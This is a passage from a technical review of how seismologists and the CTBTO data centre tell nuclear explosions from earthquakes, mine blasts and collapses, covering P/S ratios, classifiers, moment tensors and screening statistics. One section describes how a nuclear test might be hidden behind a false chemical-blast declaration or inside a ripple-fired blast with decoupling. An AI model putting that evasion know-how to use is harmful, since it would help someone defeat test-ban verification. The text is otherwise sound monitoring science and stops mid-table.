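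The 2-hertz ratio alone is a poor discriminant and would misclassify about 31% of events. The 8-hertz ratio alone would misclassify about 7%, and the two together about 3%. The last figure comes from the *Mahalanobis distance* Δ, the gap between the two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations of the score. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same shape, a cutoff halfway between the averages has an error rate of Φ(−Δ/2), which is about 3% for the Δ of 3.8 here.

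For the five frequencies at MDJ, Kim and colleagues obtained

*D* = −4.73 + 19.05*r*₆ − 16.58*r*₇ − 13.27*r*₈ + 55.51*r*₉ − 9.99*r*₁₀.

Δ² was 27.1, and the expected error rate was 0.47%. That rate was calculated from the bell-curve assumption, not by counting mistakes, since 24 events are far too few to measure an error rate of about one in 200. The weights are also uncertain, because the team had to estimate 25 quantities (ten averages, five variances and ten correlations) from 24 events.

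### The North Korean test of September 2017 and the events after it

North Korea's sixth and largest nuclear test, on 3 September 2017, had a magnitude of 6.1. An event of about magnitude 4 followed eight and a half minutes later, and more than a dozen small ones occurred over the next months. Governments and the press wanted to know whether any of these was another test. A Chinese monitoring unit at first identified a magnitude 3.6 event on 23 September as an explosion, but later reports called it a probable earthquake.

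Walter and colleagues measured Pn/Lg and Pg/Lg between 2 and 4 hertz at station MDJ, averaged over the three directions of motion. The ratios clearly separated all six North Korean tests from earthquakes in the Korean Peninsula, the Yellow Sea and north-eastern China. At a second station, INCN in South Korea, the 2017 test had almost no distinct S wave, while a magnitude 5.4 South Korean earthquake that November had a very strong one. Pn/Lg did not depend on the size of the test, but Pg/Lg seemed to rise with it in the horizontal recordings only. The team suspected that the shape of the mountain or the depth of the tests was responsible.

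The event eight and a half minutes after the test had a P/S ratio like an earthquake's, which separated it from the explosions. The shape of its long-period waves indicated that the cavity left by the bomb had collapsed. To tell a collapse from an earthquake, Walter and colleagues added a second ratio, Lg at 1 to 2 hertz divided by Lg at 2 to 4 hertz. The collapse had little high-frequency energy, so this ratio was much higher for the collapse than for the tests and the earthquakes.

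The later events that the Livermore team could measure, in September, October and December 2017, matched earthquakes on both ratios. Their timing also did not follow the daily pattern of mine blasting. Kim and colleagues called them aftershocks of the test, but the Livermore team preferred "probable earthquakes", because its colleagues had located them 4 to 8 kilometres north of the test site and because related events had occurred in 2014 and perhaps as early as 2011. The P/S ratio cannot settle this disagreement, because it does not distinguish earthquakes set off by a bomb from other earthquakes.

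The small events were a hard test of the method for Kim and colleagues. An explosion of magnitude 3 there would yield about 100 tonnes, well below what the CTBTO says its network can reliably identify. With data from station MDJ alone, their function classified 11 of the 13 events as earthquakes and two as explosions.

One of the two, on 7 February 2018, came 23 seconds after another event, whose waves contaminated the recording. The other, on 9 December 2017, is more troubling because a very similar event, 26 minutes later and within about 330 metres, scored near the middle of the earthquakes. The first event's ratios happened to peak between 6 and 9 hertz, almost exactly the band that the function used, but were ordinary above 10 hertz. When the team averaged the ratios with those from one or two more stations, in Russia and South Korea, all 13 events were classified as earthquakes. That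 total includes the cavity collapse, because the function was trained on two kinds of event and can only assign an event to one of them.

Kitov and Rozhkov reported a much larger separation. They compared the six tests with six of the smaller events, including the collapse, using four stations and six frequency bands from 1–2 to 6–12 hertz. With three stations combined, Δ² exceeded 100 above 4 hertz, which means an error rate below one in a million under the bell-curve formula. In the highest band at USRK, a group of sensors in Russia, the smaller events' squared distance from the average explosion was more than 21,000 on the same scale.

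Such a figure is possible partly because the explosions were so alike. All six took place in the same small area and their waves took nearly the same paths, so their ratios hardly varied, and any different event was many standard deviations away. An explosion elsewhere in the country might not fall within this tight group. Kitov and Rozhkov warned against extending the result to natural earthquakes in the area.

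Rigobert Tibi of Sandia National Laboratories covered more of the country in *Discrimination of Seismic Events (2006 to 2020) in North Korea* (2021). He included two events of magnitude 3.6 to 3.8 in the south, from June 2019 and May 2020, that were 330 to 400 kilometres from the test site. He combined Pg/Lg and Pn/Lg, taking the P wave from one frequency band and Lg from another, in a quadratic discriminant function. This function can draw a curved boundary between explosions and earthquakes because it does not assume that their ratios scatter in the same way.

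The two types of ratio worked better together than either did alone. The function correctly classified the six tests and the earthquakes that followed the last one, and it identified both southern events as natural earthquakes. As in the Livermore study, P/Lg ratios separated the collapse from the explosions but not clearly from the earthquakes.

### Very small events at close range

Events below about magnitude 3 may be recorded clearly only at stations within about 200 kilometres. Analysts then have to use higher frequencies, and the ratio becomes less reliable. The waves pass mainly through the uneven upper crust, and local conditions along the path and under the station can change the ratio as much as the source does. The waves from a small explosion also vary with direction, so some stations may record misleadingly strong S waves.

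Four experiments supplied events of known cause for measuring the error rate. Between 2010 and 2016, researchers set off 90 buried charges, with magnitudes between 0.6 and 2.3, in Nevada, Wyoming, Washington and California, mostly to study the crust. Temporary and permanent stations also recorded nearly 300 earthquakes. Even so, six of the California charges were mislabeled at first, because the US Geological Survey had listed them as earthquakes.

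Kong, Walter and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Physics Informed Neural Network Performance for Seismic Discrimination*, measured the ratio of P waves to S waves at frequencies from 10 to 18 hertz, using recordings made within 250 kilometres of the source. They classified a recording as an explosion if its P waves were stronger than its S waves. This rule misclassified about 10% of the earthquake recordings and about 35% of the explosion recordings.

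These rates are for single stations. Averaging over many stations makes the ratio more reliable, as it did for the North Korean events. But as with mb:Ms, averaging cannot remove an error that all the stations share, such as unusually strong S waves from the rock around an explosion. There might also be only one or two stations within 200 kilometres of a clandestine test, whereas the American experiments often had dozens.

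Comparing two magnitudes of the same event can also help at these distances. In *Magnitude-based discrimination of man-made seismic events from naturally occurring earthquakes in Utah*, Koper, Pechmann and colleagues (2016) compared a magnitude based on the strongest shaking with one based on how long the shaking lasts. Soft layers near the surface trap the waves of a shallow event and prolong the shaking, which raises the duration-based magnitude relative to the other.

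Among 6,846 Utah earthquakes, the difference between the two averaged 0.44 units lower for events caused by coal mining than for natural ones. With the best cutoff, the test would correctly classify 83% of natural earthquakes and misclassify 15% of the mining events as natural. A set of 3,723 confirmed or likely explosions also had low values. But this is really a test of depth, so it would not distinguish these events from a natural earthquake that was equally shallow.

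### Machine-learning classifiers

A neural network can learn from the whole recording instead of a few chosen ratios. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Deep Learning with Physics Based Features in Explosion-Earthquake Discrimination*, trained one on the four American experiments. They scored it by the chance that it rates a random explosion recording as more explosion-like than a random earthquake recording. In regions it had trained on, the network scored 0.99, compared with 0.872 for the P/S ratio.

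They then trained the network on three of the regions and tested it on the fourth. The network's performance fell sharply, while the P/S ratio's fell only a little. A network that also received the P/S ratio did best in all four regions. In the 2024 study, Kong and colleagues instead penalised the network during training whenever it disagreed with the P/S rule. This did not reliably help in new regions, because the rule was wrong for about 24% of the recordings.

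Newer classifiers are accurate on recordings from the region where they were trained. In *An Interpretable Physics Informed Multi-Stream Deep Learning Architecture*, Srivastava, Faber and Srivastava (2026) trained a network on 3,000 recordings each of earthquakes, blasts and noise from the US Pacific Northwest. It correctly classified 97.6% of 900 further recordings from the same collection. It mistook 9 of 300 blasts for earthquakes and 8 of 300 earthquakes for blasts. At that rate, 10,000 earthquakes would still produce about 270 false alarms.

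*Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination* (Kharita, Denolle and colleagues, 2026) used the same regional collection of about 200,000 recordings and added a fourth class for surface events such as rockfalls and avalanches. Its best neural networks were right 92% to 94% of the time. About 99% of the explosions were probable quarry blasts.

One of the simpler models, which worked from a list of measured features, relied heavily on the hour of the day. Quarries blast during working hours, so the hour helps remove blasts from an earthquake catalogue, but it would be useless against a government that chose the hour of its test.

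The networks did worse on unfamiliar data. One network often classified surface events from around the world as explosions, and it confused blasts recorded within 50 kilometres with surface events. Kharita and colleagues added examples of both kinds to the training data. The network then did better on the surface events but still did poorly on the nearby blasts, and worse than the original version had. A second, smaller network did better on outside data, and its final version was still more than 90% accurate on data from its home region.

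*Convolutional Neural Networks Versus P/S Amplitude Ratios in Low-Yield Seismic Event Discrimination* (Rathnayaka, Maguire and colleagues, 2025) applied a neural network trained in the United States to seismic events at the Kiruna mine in northern Sweden. That network was less than 90% accurate at telling earthquakes from mine blasts. A network trained at Kiruna was at least 90% accurate at telling apart any two of earthquakes, mine blasts and other mining-related events, which the P/S ratio could not match.

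The cause may be the type of blast rather than the unfamiliar geology. The American charges were single explosions near the surface, whereas the mine fires a rapid series of charges 800 to 900 metres down. Rathnayaka and colleagues could not tell whether the blast type or the geology mattered more. Either would be a problem for test-ban monitoring, since a secret nuclear test could be in unfamiliar rock and also differ from every blast in the training data.

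A network can perform well in a new region if analysts retrain it on events from there, according to the conference abstract *Effective U.S. Event Classification Through Model Ensembling*. But retraining requires a local catalogue of events already labelled as blasts or earthquakes. Few explosions have been recorded near the North Korean test site, so *Learning Event Classification in North-East China Using Augmented Data* (2025) describes supplementing them with computer-generated seismograms. These can only be as realistic as the model of how explosions make S waves, the part of the physics that seismologists understand least.

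### Regions without recorded nuclear explosions

A boundary that works for one station and region may be wrong for another, and poor signals can put an event on the wrong side of it. Seismologists can correct much of this by recording more earthquakes, which happen in most parts of the world. But most regions have never had a nuclear test, so their explosion values have to come from other places or from chemical blasts.

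With enough local earthquakes for comparison, an analyst can notice that a new event has an unusually high P/S ratio. To rule out an explosion, the analyst also has to know how low the ratio of an explosion in that region could be. Walter and colleagues note that some Soviet nuclear tests, buried much deeper than their size required, had P/S ratios that did not identify them well. Several of North Korea's six tests were probably also very deep for their size, yet all six could be identified by their ratios, and nobody has fully explained the difference.

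Agencies have been cautious about relying on the ratio. *Systematic Seismic Events Discrimination Methods at the Kenya National Data Centre (N090)* (Mulwa, 2023) reports that the centre, which advises Kenya's government on suspicious events, uses the ratio only occasionally and works mainly from location, depth, mb:Ms and the direction of slip. The International Data Centre in Vienna does not use the ratio to screen out events.

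## Mine blasts, mine collapses and declared explosions

A high P/S ratio can show that an event was an explosion, but not that it was nuclear. Mines and quarries routinely set off large chemical explosions, and methods for telling explosions from earthquakes don't screen them out. An early study of mining and the test ban, published by the US National Academies, found that seismic waves probably can't be used to tell a nuclear explosion sealed in rock from a chemical one if all the chemical explosive goes off at once. Mining events commonly have magnitudes between 3 and 4. The top of that range matches a sealed 1-kilotonne nuclear test, the size the treaty's negotiators used as an example.

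Seismologists can identify many mine blasts because miners rarely set off all their explosives at once. A single large explosion would shake the mine and its neighbours without breaking the rock any better.

### Charges fired in sequence

Miners usually drill rows of holes, fill them with explosive and fire them a fraction of a second apart, which is called ripple firing. In surface coal mines, the delay is often under 25 milliseconds between neighbouring holes and ranges from 50 to more than 250 milliseconds between rows. The charges also lie in weak rock near the surface, and much of their energy goes into breaking and throwing that rock. According to the National Academies, in the same rock, a single sealed explosion transfers energy into seismic waves about 10 times as effectively as a large ripple-fired blast at long periods, and up to 100 times as effectively at high frequencies.

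The delays leave a regular pattern in the spectrum, which shows how strong the waves are at each frequency. Suppose that two equal charges fire τ seconds apart. At a frequency of 1/τ, the second charge's waves run exactly one cycle behind the first's, so the two add up. At half that frequency they run half a cycle behind and cancel. For *N* equal charges with equal delays, the amplitude at frequency *f* is that of a single charge multiplied by

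|sin(π*N*f*τ*) / sin(π*f*τ*)|.

This factor reaches *N* at every multiple of 1/τ and is much smaller in between.

The Centralia coal mine in Washington State has produced blasts with magnitudes of up to 3.5. According to *Observation and Modeling of Ripple-Fired Explosions at the Centralia Mine, Washington*, its most common delays were 25 milliseconds within rows and 84 milliseconds between rows. These give

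- 1/0.025 = 40 hertz, so the delays within rows produce peaks at 40 hertz, 80 hertz and so on;
- 1/0.084 ≈ 11.9 hertz, so the delays between rows produce peaks at about 11.9, 23.8 and 35.7 hertz.

A monitoring station might record only one of these peaks. According to Coyne and colleagues, the treaty's seismic stations must cover frequencies only up to 16 hertz. A delay must be at least 1/16 of a second, or about 63 milliseconds, to produce a peak within that range. Kvaerna (2004) describes regular blasts of 120 to 240 tons in underground mines in the Khibiny massif, on Russia's Kola Peninsula, with many delays of 20 to 35 milliseconds. Delays of that length would put the first peak between about 29 and 50 hertz, above the required range.

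Imprecise detonators blur the pattern further. If ten rows fire 84 milliseconds apart on average, with random timing errors that have a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, the peak at 11.9 hertz loses about a fifth of its height and the one at 23.8 hertz loses more than half. Electronic detonators fire more precisely than the older pyrotechnic ones, so they should make the pattern clearer.

Analysts look for ripple firing in a spectrogram, a plot of frequency against time, where it appears as bands that continue through the recording. *Discriminating ripple-fire explosions with high frequency (>20 Hz) data* describes a blind test of this method on 646 events recorded in Wyoming at frequencies up to 50 hertz. The two authors agreed that 151 events looked ripple-fired, and 59 of those were known quarry blasts. The collection contained 176 known ripple-fired blasts, so they recognised only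 a third of them. Their rate of false identifications is harder to judge because more than half of the events had no known cause.

Clear bands are therefore good evidence of ripple firing, but their absence does not rule it out. Lightning, a wiring mistake or the shock from neighbouring holes can also disrupt the firing sequence and set off a large part of a blast at once, which makes it look more like a single explosion. The National Academies' study estimates that this happens in about one in 20 closely instrumented blasts, though the figure comes from one expert's personal communication.

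### Place, hour, sound and satellite images

Mines blast repeatedly in the same place, so analysts can compare a new recording with earlier ones from the same mine. They need a good location to do this, because the uncertainty in a seismic location can cover more than one mine. They also need earlier blasts of the same type. Kozyrev and colleagues (2004) compared a surface explosion and an underground one only 300 metres apart. At a station in Finland about 300 kilometres away, the signal from the underground explosion was ten times as strong between 2 and 4 hertz, but the signal from the surface explosion was much stronger above 10 hertz.

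Time of day also helps identify blasts, because many mines blast on a schedule. Malovichko (2012), in *Discrimination of blasts in mine seismology*, measured the time between each event and the nearest scheduled blasting time and found this effective at several mines. Suppose a mine fires 90% of its blasts within the same hour each day. Earthquakes happen at any hour, so only about 4% of them fall within that one. A blast is then about 22 times as likely as an earthquake to fall within that hour. The probability that an event in that hour is a blast also depends on how common blasts and earthquakes are in the area.

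An event during working hours suggests a human cause, but its timing cannot show whether it was a mine blast or a nuclear test. The same problem arises with daytime events near Lop Nor, China's nuclear test site.

Open-pit blasts push on the air as well as the ground. The National Academies' study reports large and characteristic infrasound signals from mining explosions, whereas a hidden nuclear test would probably be deep underground. Infrasound that matches the location and time of a seismic event therefore suggests an ordinary surface blast. It doesn't rule out a second explosion underneath, and a blast deep in an underground mine may produce little infrasound.

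Satellite images can show whether there is a pit at the estimated location and whether it has changed. The monitoring network has no satellites, although the treaty text published by the CTBTO commits members to examining satellite monitoring as a possible addition. For now, governments can use their own satellites. *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024) points out that a government may not want to share such evidence if it would reveal secret capabilities, and that other governments may not trust it. A clear image of a working pit makes a mine blast plausible but doesn't prove that one occurred.

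### Collapses

Mine collapses, some of them deliberate, also cause seismic events. At the White Pine copper mine in Michigan, miners blew up 72 rock pillars with 59 tons of explosive. The charges made only weak seismic signals, but regional stations recorded the collapse that followed, at a magnitude of no more than 3.1. Accidental collapses can be much larger, such as the one at the Solvay mine in Wyoming in 1995, which reached magnitude 5.2. According to the National Academies' study, large collapses resemble earthquakes on some seismic measures and explosions on others.

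In a collapse the rock moves inward, the opposite of an explosion. Seismologists can detect this by estimating the *moment tensor*, a description of the forces at the source. With suitably chosen axes, it reduces to three numbers, one for each of three perpendicular directions. A positive number means an outward push and a negative one an inward pull:

- an ideal explosion is (1, 1, 1);
- slip on a fault is (1, 0, −1);
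- the closing of a flat cavity is roughly (−1, −1, −3), with the strongest pull vertical if the cavity is horizontal.

A single angle, δ, summarises how far the source as a whole pushes outward or pulls inward. If the three numbers are λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃, then

sin δ = (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃) / √(3(λ₁² + λ₂² + λ₃²)).

The angle δ is +90° for the ideal explosion and 0° for the slip. For the closing cavity, sin δ is −5/√33, or about −0.87, so δ is about −60°.

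Alvizuri and colleagues estimated moment tensors for three mine events, including the ones in Tennessee and on the Kola Peninsula that the data centre had tested with mb:Ms. They proposed a source, computed the seismograms that it would produce at each station and compared these with the recordings. They repeated this 40 million times. The best fits, along with their results for some events of known cause, were as follows:

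| Event | δ |
|---|---|
| North Korea's six nuclear tests | +53° to +66° |
| South Korean earthquakes of 2016 and 2017 | −3° |
| Kiruna, Sweden, May 2020 | −50° |
| Tennessee, August 2021 | −70° |
| Kola Peninsula, March 2022 | −70° |
| Collapse after North Korea's 2017 test | −76° |

All three mine events fit a collapse. The one at Kiruna, an underground iron mine, is the most instructive because the data centre had not screened it out. It had an mb of 4.7 and an Ms of 3.0. The difference of 1.7 is far above the limit of 0.64 for screening out an event, and also above the explosion average of 1.4. Alvizuri and colleagues also list an Ms of 3.9 for the event, which would reduce the difference to 0.8, still too high to screen it out of the bulletin.

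The team used recordings from 116 stations, some in the monitoring network and others that share their data openly. The network's 27 sensors alone gave a δ of −36°, which also points to a collapse but is closer to the values for earthquakes. The data centre had only failed to rule out an explosion at Kiruna, although Alvizuri and colleagues describe the event in their conclusions as "screened as explosive".

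The data centre screened out the Kola event and filed the Tennessee event under "insufficient data", so it had put three similar collapses into three different categories. For the Tennessee event, the team used 42 stations, most of them outside the monitoring network, and cited a news report about the collapsed mine.

Moment tensors could help with screening, as Alvizuri and colleagues propose, but the best fit can make the answer look more certain than it is. The team also calculated the most probable source type, given all the sources that fitted reasonably well. For the 2017 South Korean earthquake, this calculation gave −45°, not far from the −55° it gave for each of the three mine collapses. Closer stations and a better model of the local rock can narrow the range of sources that fit, but a remote area may have neither.

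### Voluntary declarations

The people who run a mine usually know what they blasted and when. Under the treaty's confidence-building measures, governments can pass this information on to the CTBTO. Each is asked to

- report any single chemical explosion of 300 tonnes of TNT equivalent or more, beforehand if possible, with its place, time, layout and purpose, and the amount and type of explosive;
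- describe its other chemical explosions above 300 tonnes in a yearly update, including where they take place and how often.

Governments may also invite inspectors or other states to visit the sites, and may help to calibrate the monitoring stations.

These measures are voluntary. According to the US government's analysis of the treaty, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Confidence-Building Measures*, the United States wanted them to be mandatory. Many other states thought that this could be too burdensome and doubted that the information would be useful.

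The analysis also interprets a "single explosion" as one in which at least 300 tonnes go off simultaneously. Large ripple-fired blasts belong in the yearly update, so governments need not announce each one. The regular 120 to 240 ton underground blasts at Khibiny fall below the threshold.

There is little public evidence that states have used the measures much. CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) lists them as part of the verification system, but the CTBTO's annual report for 2025 has no chapter on them, though it has chapters on the monitoring stations, the data centre and on-site inspections. The yearly updates are not due to begin until the treaty enters into force. The United States has said it intends to provide all the information requested. A Canadian law would require anyone who sets off a single chemical explosion of 300 tonnes or more to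 notify the authorities, but the Department of Justice Canada marks that provision as not in force.

The National Academies proposed that, in the treaty's first year, mines that use more than 300 tonnes of explosive in a blast report the times and locations of three of their largest blasts, ideally with the delays and the amount of explosive fired at each delay. Operators of the few mines whose signals remained ambiguous could allow a monitoring system on site. Many mines already have seismographs within a kilometre or two of their blasts to check that the shaking stays within legal limits, and these recordings could help answer questions about a particular event.

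### How calibration reduces ambiguity

A blast with a known time and place lets seismologists measure how long its waves take to reach each station. Suppose the waves reach one station 1.5 seconds later than the standard tables predict, because they travel through the rock along the way more slowly than average. At 8 kilometres per second, that delay corresponds to 12 kilometres of travel, so it could noticeably distort an estimated location. Analysts can then subtract 1.5 seconds from that station's arrival times for later events in the same area. With similar corrections at several stations, they may be able to assign an event to one mine rather than another.

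Calibration explosions can also add examples to the reference set for regions that have never had a nuclear test. A buried chemical charge fired all at once is a good substitute because its seismic waves are so similar to those of a nuclear explosion. Ripple-fired blasts are less suitable because the delays between charges and the loose rock change the signal. According to the US analysis, calibration explosions can be smaller than 300 tonnes, although results from a small, shallow charge may not apply to a larger, deeper test.

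### What a false declaration could hide

A government could announce a 500-tonne chemical explosion and set off a nuclear device of the same yield instead. The seismic signal would match the announcement if it described a single buried charge. Inspectors could check beforehand whether the explosives were there, but only if the government invited them. Escaping radioactive gas might reveal the test afterwards, unless the rock held it in.

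A nuclear test could also take place during a genuine mine blast. Calculations cited in the National Academies' study indicate that a single concentrated explosion within a large ripple-fired blast is detectable if it provides more than about 10% of the total energy. In a combined explosion of 1,000 tonnes, a test of up to about 100 tonnes could therefore go undetected. However, a sealed explosion produces much stronger waves for its size than a surface blast does, so the tester would probably also need to muffle it by setting it off in a large cavity. According to the study, this *decoupling* weakens the waves by a factor of 10 to 100.

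A detailed declaration is harder to fake, because other governments can compare it with the recordings. If a mine reports rows fired 84 milliseconds apart, a nearby station should record a peak at about 11.9 hertz. If the peak is missing, the declaration may be false, but the detonators may also have misfired or noise at the station may have hidden the peak. Recordings from earlier blasts at the same mine would show how often the peak is missing when nothing is wrong.

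## How the data centre combines the tests, and what stays unclassified

Depth, location, surface waves and P/S ratios each help with only some events. The data centre in Vienna handles about 36,000 events a year and applies one fixed rule to whichever results it has. The rule removes about a third of the events. It leaves roughly 5,000 a year that the data centre tested but for which it could not rule out an explosion, although no state has declared a nuclear test since 2017.

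### From automatic lists to the reviewed bulletin

Software produces three successive lists of events, which run an hour and a half, four hours and six hours behind real time, according to Graham and Le Bras in *Twenty years of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) statistics*. The later lists include data that arrived late or that the data centre had to request from auxiliary stations.

Analysts then work through the third list. They correct the arrival times and wave types the software assigned, add waves it missed and delete events they judge to be false. They also scan the recordings for events the software missed, and a program called NET-VISA has suggested candidates since 2018. According to Graham and Le Bras, analysts reject about half the events on the third list and change the timing of 47% of the wave arrivals in the bulletin.

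To enter the Reviewed Event Bulletin, an event needs recordings from at least three primary stations, and its measurements must reach a minimum total weight. Analysts also keep a longer list with looser criteria. From 2000 to 2020, the longer list grew to 818,394 events and the bulletin to 666,465, so about 152,000 events that analysts built never reached the screening stage. The target for publishing the bulletin is 10 days, and Coyne and colleagues say it will shorten to 48 hours once the treaty is in force.

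In 2024, the CTBTO compared the bulletin with an independent one for the same three days in September. Saragiotis, Fernando and colleagues report in *A comparison of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletins with a baseline* that the analysts' bulletin contained 61 of the 63 events with an mb of at least 4.0, or 96.8%, one event short of the 98% target. For events with an mb of at least 3.5, it contained 156 of 169, or 92.3%. Three days is a small sample, but it suggests that the bulletin misses some events large enough for screening.

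### The scoring rule

Once the reviewed bulletin is out, a program scores each event on depth, on mb:Ms and, for events at sea, on underwater sound. A positive score means that the measurement is inconsistent with an explosion. Zero or a negative score means that the test could not exclude one. Villagrán and colleagues give the rule, which amounts to this:

1. If the event's mb is below 3.5, it is "not considered".
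2. If the program could not compute any score, the event has "insufficient data".
3. If at least one score is positive, the event is "screened out".
4. Otherwise it is "not screened out".

Only the sign of a score matters. The collapse on the Kola Peninsula scored 0.23 on mb:Ms, according to Alvizuri and colleagues, which was enough to remove it from the bulletin. The Kiruna collapse scored −2.03 and stayed. A negative score can't offset a positive one, so an event with −2.03 on mb:Ms and 0.01 on depth would also be removed.

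The data centre publishes the screening results in two further bulletins. One repeats every reviewed event with its category, and the other omits the events that the program screened out. States then use their own national data centres to examine events that concern them, as *Putting the CTBT into practice* explains. The reviewed bulletin has 117 email subscribers and the screened one has only 15, so few states seem to start from the screened list. The data centre's training courses for national staff don't cover the screening categories either, which Villagrán and colleagues regard as a gap.

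The limit of 3.5 leaves out explosions that the treaty bans. Saragiotis and colleagues estimate that a bomb with a yield of around 100 tonnes, packed tightly into hard rock with no attempt at concealment, would reach an mb of 3.5. But a lower limit would bring in many more earthquakes. The number of events in the bulletin rises about 21-fold (10^1.33) for each unit drop in magnitude. Lowering the limit to 3.0 would mean about 4.6 times as many events to screen, if the network could detect them all. It can't, since Graham and Le Bras find that the bulletin is complete only down to about 3.9.

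An event has no mb when only stations within about 2,200 kilometres detect it, according to Saragiotis and colleagues. The program records a missing score as −999. If the database does the same for a missing mb, the rule would label the event "not considered" regardless of its size.

### How many events stay in the bulletin

The reviewed bulletin has listed between 34,000 and 39,000 events in every year since 2009 except 2011, when the Tōhoku earthquake in Japan and its aftershocks pushed the number to nearly 45,000. Villagrán and colleagues used the years 2012 to 2024 as their benchmark because the network had become fairly stable by then. For a year with 36,000 events, their shares work out as follows:

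| Category | Share | Events a year |
|---|---|---|
| Screened out | 32% | about 11,500 |
| Not considered (mb below 3.5) | 35% | about 12,600 |
| Insufficient data | 19% | about 6,900 |
| Not screened out | 14% | about 5,000 |

The screened bulletin therefore still contains about 68% of the events. Most of these were too small or too poorly recorded to test. The program screened out about 70% of the events it did test.

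Size makes a large difference. Most of the figures below come from the poster by Villagrán and colleagues, and the two marked with an asterisk are 100% minus the others.

| mb | Screened out | Insufficient data | Not screened out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 to 4 | 45% | 38% | 17%* |
| 4 to 4.5 | 60%* | 20% | 20% |
| Above 6 | about 95% | 2% | about 5% |

The "not screened out" share is higher between 4 and 4.5 than below 4, probably because many of the smaller events have no measurable surface waves and are classed as "insufficient data" instead. Above 4.5, stronger signals at more stations make it easier to exclude an explosion.

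Adding stations has not shortened the screened bulletin. Between 2001 and 2024, the number of stations contributing to the reviewed bulletin rose from 68 to 208, and the share of events with insufficient data fell from 38% to 18%. But the larger network also detects more small events, and the "not considered" share rose from 22% to 38%.

From 2018 to 2024 the data centre labelled about 34,000 events "not screened out", and no state declared a test. Over the whole benchmark period about 66,000 events received this label, including four nuclear tests, all North Korean. The bulletin's magnitudes for those four give mb − Ms values between 0.9 and 1.2, well above the limit of 0.64, so mb:Ms could not have screened them out. If there were no secret tests, about one in 16,000 events with this label was a nuclear explosion, so the label alone is little reason for suspicion.

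### Why the data centre presumes an explosion

A statistical test starts from a *null hypothesis*, an assumption that stands unless the data contradict it strongly enough. According to Anderson and Selby, the null hypothesis for screening is that the event has the characteristics of an explosion at a single point. The data centre could instead have presumed an earthquake until the measurements ruled that out.

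The choice matters most when the recordings are poor. Suppose the average explosion and the average earthquake are three standard deviations apart on some discriminant when the recordings are good, but only one apart when they are poor, because noise widens both distributions. The analyst sets each test to reject a true null hypothesis 2.5% of the time.

| Presumption | Error | Good recordings | Poor recordings |
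|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Explosions removed | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Explosion | Earthquakes kept | 15% | 83% |
| Earthquake | Explosions missed | 15% | 83% |
| Earthquake | Earthquakes flagged | 2.5% | 2.5% |

If the analyst presumes that an event is an earthquake, a government can hide a test by making it hard to record. If the presumption is an explosion, a test with a weak signal stays in the bulletin, but so do thousands of earthquakes with weak signals. The data centre has accepted a long list to limit the number of explosions it removes.

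That limit depends on knowing what explosions look like. Anderson and Taylor argued in *Application of Regularized Discrimination Analysis to Regional Seismic Event Identification* for presuming that each event recorded at a regional station is an earthquake and looking for outliers, because most of these stations had recorded few or no nuclear explosions. Their data consisted of 412 earthquakes and four explosions. The method distinguished the explosions well, but four were too few to estimate how often it would miss one.

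Even a much larger set of explosions can't confirm an error rate of 2.5% very precisely. *Event Characterization Development and Analysis at the Prototype IDC* describes a trial of the early screening criteria on 93 past tests in Nevada and at Semipalatinsk. If the criteria had kept all 93 in the bulletin, the true rate of wrongly removed explosions could still have been about 3%.

### The cost of letting any test clear an event

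There is a good argument for letting one positive score decide, because an explosion has to be consistent with every measurement, and one clear contradiction should be enough to rule it out. For example, a seismic event 300 kilometres down is not an explosion, whatever its surface waves look like.

But each test can be wrong, and each gives a real explosion another chance to leave the bulletin. If three tests each have a 2.5% chance of wrongly clearing an explosion, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

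1 − 0.975³ ≈ 7.3%.

The figure of 2.5% corresponds to the 1.96 standard errors in the mb:Ms rule. The real total is probably lower, because the depth test has an extra margin of 10 kilometres and the underwater test applies only at sea. Only two tests apply to an explosion on land, which gives a total of 4.9%. The calculation also assumes that the tests work as designed. If an analyst mistakes a later wave for a depth phase, the result can be wrong but look certain, and no error term accounts for that mistake.

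This problem helps explain why the data centre doesn't use the P/S ratio. The prototype data centre had included the ratio among its screening criteria, and Coyne and colleagues still listed regional measurements as a criterion in 2012. In a report on its 2011 science conference, CTBTO (2022) called both the regional criterion and mb:Ms experimental and said they needed further development and validation. Working Group B, where member states' experts discuss verification, later decided against using the P/S score because, according to Villagrán and colleagues, it would increase the chance of screening out an explosion. The program still computes and stores the score.

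A fourth independent test that was wrong 2.5% of the time would raise the total from 7.3% to 9.6%. If that fourth test were the P/S test and it wrongly cleared 10% of explosions, the total would be 16.6%. Nobody knows how often the P/S test wrongly clears explosions in regions without recorded nuclear explosions.

If the data centre used the P/S ratio, it could probably screen out many of the 5,000 earthquakes and other events that remain each year, including some whose surface waves are too weak for mb:Ms. But the scoring rule has no way to use the ratio to identify explosions, which is its main strength, because a very high P/S ratio would give a negative score and the rule treats all negative scores alike. North Korea's tests, which the ratio identified clearly, are in the same category as thousands of ordinary earthquakes. A state can use the ratio in its own analysis to decide which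 of these events to examine first.

### Fisher's and Tippett's methods

Statisticians have long had ways to combine several tests without letting the overall error grow. Anderson and Selby presented two of them to Working Group B in 2012. Both start from each test's p-value for the explosion hypothesis.

Tippett's method looks only at the smallest p-value, as the data centre's rule in effect does, but makes the limit stricter as the number of tests grows. For *k* tests and an overall error rate of α, the limit is

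1 − (1 − α)^(1/*k*).

For three tests and an overall rate of 2.5%, each test gets a limit of 0.84%, which corresponds to 2.39 standard errors instead of 1.96. With Anderson and Selby's figures for explosions, the constant in the mb:Ms rule would fall from 0.64 to about 0.47. The Kola collapse would then have stayed in the bulletin, since its mb − Ms was 0.4 and the error term would have added about 0.24. More earthquakes would also stay in the bulletin.

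Fisher's method uses all the p-values. It computes

*X* = −2(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₖ)

and compares *X* with a chi-squared distribution with 2*k* degrees of freedom, which is how *X* would vary for real explosions if the tests were independent. For two tests this gives a combined p-value of *q*(1 − ln *q*), where *q* is the product of the two. Three made-up events show how the methods differ at an overall rate of 2.5%. The first column of outcomes is for a rule that removes an event if either p-value is below 0.025.

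| p-values | Either below 0.025 | Tippett | Fisher (combined p-value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 and 0.5 | removed | kept | kept (0.056) |
| 0.01 and 0.9 | removed | removed | kept (0.051) |
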